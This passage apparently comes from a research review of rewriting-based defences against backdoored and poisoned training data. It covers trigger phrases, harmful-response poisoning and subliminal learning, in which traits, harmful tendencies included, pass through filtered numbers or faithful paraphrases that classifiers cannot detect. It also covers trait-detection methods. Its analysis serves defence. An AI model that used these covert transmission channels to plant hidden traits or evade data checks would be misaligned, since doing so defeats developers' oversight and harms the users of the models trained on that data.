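All five attacks used fixed words or phrases as triggers. If the trigger were a topic or a fact, a faithful rewrite would have to keep it. For example, a paraphraser might change "Current year: 2024" to "It is now 2024", which removes the exact phrase but keeps the date. Negation posed the same problem in fact checking, where the cue was part of the meaning. Rewriting is more likely to remove a stylistic trigger, because rewriters tend to impose their own style, but an instruction to preserve the author's voice would protect it.

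Another of Halloran and Bhatt's experiments gives indirect evidence. They poisoned 2% of a set of 5,000 examples with harmful content but no trigger, so rewriting could not work by breaking up a trigger phrase. The poison raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 13.1% to 69.1%. Plain paraphrasing lowered it only to 61.9% and closed-book rewriting to 59.8%, while open-book rewriting lowered it to 31.1%. The rewriter had to change the harmful content itself, and the harmless examples used in open-book rewriting evidently helped it do so.

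The response therefore matters more than the trigger. Suppose that 400 examples pair a trigger with a harmful response:

| What the rewriter does | Trigger, harmful response | Trigger, harmless response | No trigger, harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 90% of triggers | 40 | 0 | 360 |
| Corrects 90% of responses | 40 | 360 | 0 |

In the first row, the trigger still always predicts a harmful response, and the other 360 examples now train the model to be harmful without it. In the second row, only 10% of the examples with the trigger have a harmful response. The corrected examples are now counterexamples to the link between the trigger and harmful responses, even though nobody identified the trigger. This works for any kind of trigger, provided the rewriter recognises the harmful responses. It can easily recognise an openly dangerous answer but may miss a slightly slanted one.

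### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A rewriter can also add something harmful that no reader would notice. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait of another from data unrelated to it.

Researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example with the instruction "You love owls", and had it write lists of numbers, computer code or mathematical reasoning. A filter removed anything that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a "student", which started from the same base model, on the remaining data and asked it neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal was. They also trained a control student on data from a teacher without the trait. According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), students trained on the owl-loving teacher's numbers chose owls 48 percentage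 points more often than the baseline. Teachers with harmful tendencies also passed those on through numbers, even after a filter had removed numbers with negative associations.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the effect for animals and extended it to politicians. In the most striking case, a Qwen student model gave Donald Trump as its answer about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. They also trained a simple classifier to tell number lists written by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance, so inspecting the data is unlikely to reveal the teacher's preference.

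### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, if both started from the same model. A simplified version shows why. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J(x) describe how the output for a text x responds to small changes in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared error changes the student's weights by

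η · J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ,

and the overlap between this change and Δ is

η · ‖J(x)Δ‖²,

which is never negative. The content of x does not matter, so numbers can carry a preference for owls. If the student is a different model, its own matrix K(x) replaces J(x)ᵀ with K(x)ᵀ, and the step has no particular reason to point towards the teacher's trait.

The result gives the direction of the step but not its size, and many steps in different directions could hide it. It also does not directly cover a teacher that was only given an instruction, because the teacher's weights match the student's and Δ is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for that case. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and the student learns a similar shift. When they undid the student's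 shift, more than half of the trait disappeared. A shift that represents cats in one model means little in another, which would explain why transfer between different models usually fails.

This condition does not always hold. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a hidden sentiment that reached students whose base models differed from the teacher's, and that persisted when another model paraphrased every sample.

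### When the effect fails

Transfer varies widely even when teacher and student share a base model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found strong transfer in Qwen, weaker transfer in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that a preference rarely passed to the student if adding the teacher's shift directly to the base model did not produce that preference.

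Whether traits transfer also depends on the training method. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. These results may not apply to the first experiments, which used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because its procedure is not public.

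The effect can depend on context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard system prompt at the start of every example. The student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt, but 12.9% of the time without one. A developer who tested only one prompt could easily miss the trait.

These findings make subliminal learning look like an unreliable way to pass on a trait. They don't provide a dependable defence, though, because LoRA is popular and takes little compute, and many products use the same system prompt in training and deployment.

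### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases, which are much closer to rewritten training data than lists of numbers are. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects other than animals. GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love one animal, then paraphrased them as faithfully as possible. A second model discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less for fidelity on a scale from 0 to 1, and a filter removed words associated with the animal. The student, also GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

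They repeated the experiment for two of the animals with sentences that insulted the animal. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, students named the animal than controls trained on a neutral model's paraphrases did.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | – |
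| Elephant | +2.6 | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 | – |

A student could therefore come to prefer dolphins by training on faithful paraphrases of sentences that called dolphins vicious. Errors in meaning are unlikely to explain this, because another model rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases. However, no person checked a full sample. The significance tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs. Nief and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the random seed used to generate the data, so the three small effects need to be replicated.

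Blank and colleagues repeated an earlier paraphrasing experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. The model's paraphrases of the Alpaca instruction dataset passed on a preference for tigers, so the effect is not limited to one company's model.

### How closely this resembles debiasing

The paraphrasing experiments resemble a debiasing project in the step that matters most, since a model rewords existing text, a checker confirms the meaning and another model trains on the result. Their filters were stricter than those of most methods for removing cues. But they differ in other ways:

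- The original texts were machine-written. Alpaca's answers came from an OpenAI model.
- The researchers gave the rewriter a strong trait and then tested for that trait.
- All the training text came from the biased rewriter, whereas a method such as ICD leaves most examples alone.

None of these studies directly tested the ordinary case, in which a rewriter without a deliberately added trait edits part of a human-written data set to remove a cue. The evidence shows that a hidden trait can pass through faithful rewording, but not how often this would happen in normal use.

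The risk probably depends on which models are paired. BERT has a different base model from GPT-3.5, and developers usually train all of its weights, so training it on GPT-3.5's rewrites should be fairly safe. In ICD, the model rewrites its own training data, so the rewriter and student share the same base. The rewriter has no permanent trait to pass on, because it is the same model as the student. However, the teachers that favored owls also differed from their students only by an instruction. An instruction to add negations might likewise make the trained model use negation more than the edited texts alone would teach it to.

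A more practical concern is that Halloran and Bhatt's rewriter, which had lost the tendency to refuse, could pass on some of that compliance through its rewrites and weaken the defence. One of the models it protected, Llama-3.1-8B, belongs to a later generation of the same family. That model had the highest attack success rate after open-book rewriting, at 44.6%, but it also had the highest rate without any defence, so this is not evidence of transfer. Halloran and Bhatt could test for transfer by having the same rewriter reword clean data and then measuring how often a model trained on it refuses harmful requests.

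### Checkers with hidden traits, and traits nobody has named

A model that only judges text can also pass on a trait. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, the student trains on its own outputs, and a judge with a hidden preference scores each one. The preference reached the student through the scores, and removing the difference in reward between judges stopped the transfer. Transfer was not detectable when the judge had the same preference but a different base model. A checker that accepts or rejects rewrites also determines what a model learns from, so it is sensible to use an unrelated model as the checker. However, a yes-or-no filter may carry less information than a score.

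Most defences against subliminal learning require knowing the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, search for an unknown one. They have one teacher generate data for several different tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each data set and record how the weights change. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed for each task should vary. If m is the average change and S is the covariance matrix of the changes, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

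S⁻¹ m.

Suppose the changes along the trait's direction average 1 with a variance of 0.01, and those along a shared skill's direction average 3 with a variance of 1. The plain average points mostly towards the skill. If the two vary independently, dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 3 for the skill. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered animal preferences without any prior information about them, and removing the estimated direction suppressed the preferences with almost no loss of task performance.

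Applied to a rewriter, the method could find the rewriter's visible habits of wording instead of the hidden trait, because those habits are also consistent from one data set to the next. If they averaged 2 with the same variance of 0.01, they would score 200 and outweigh the trait. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the method always returns some direction, and recommend exaggerating that direction in the model to see what changes.

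A less demanding check is to have two unrelated models rewrite the same data, train a student on each version, and compare the students' answers to questions far from the task. Asking the questions with the system prompt used in training would make a hidden trait more likely to appear, but the comparison can reveal only traits that the questions touch on.
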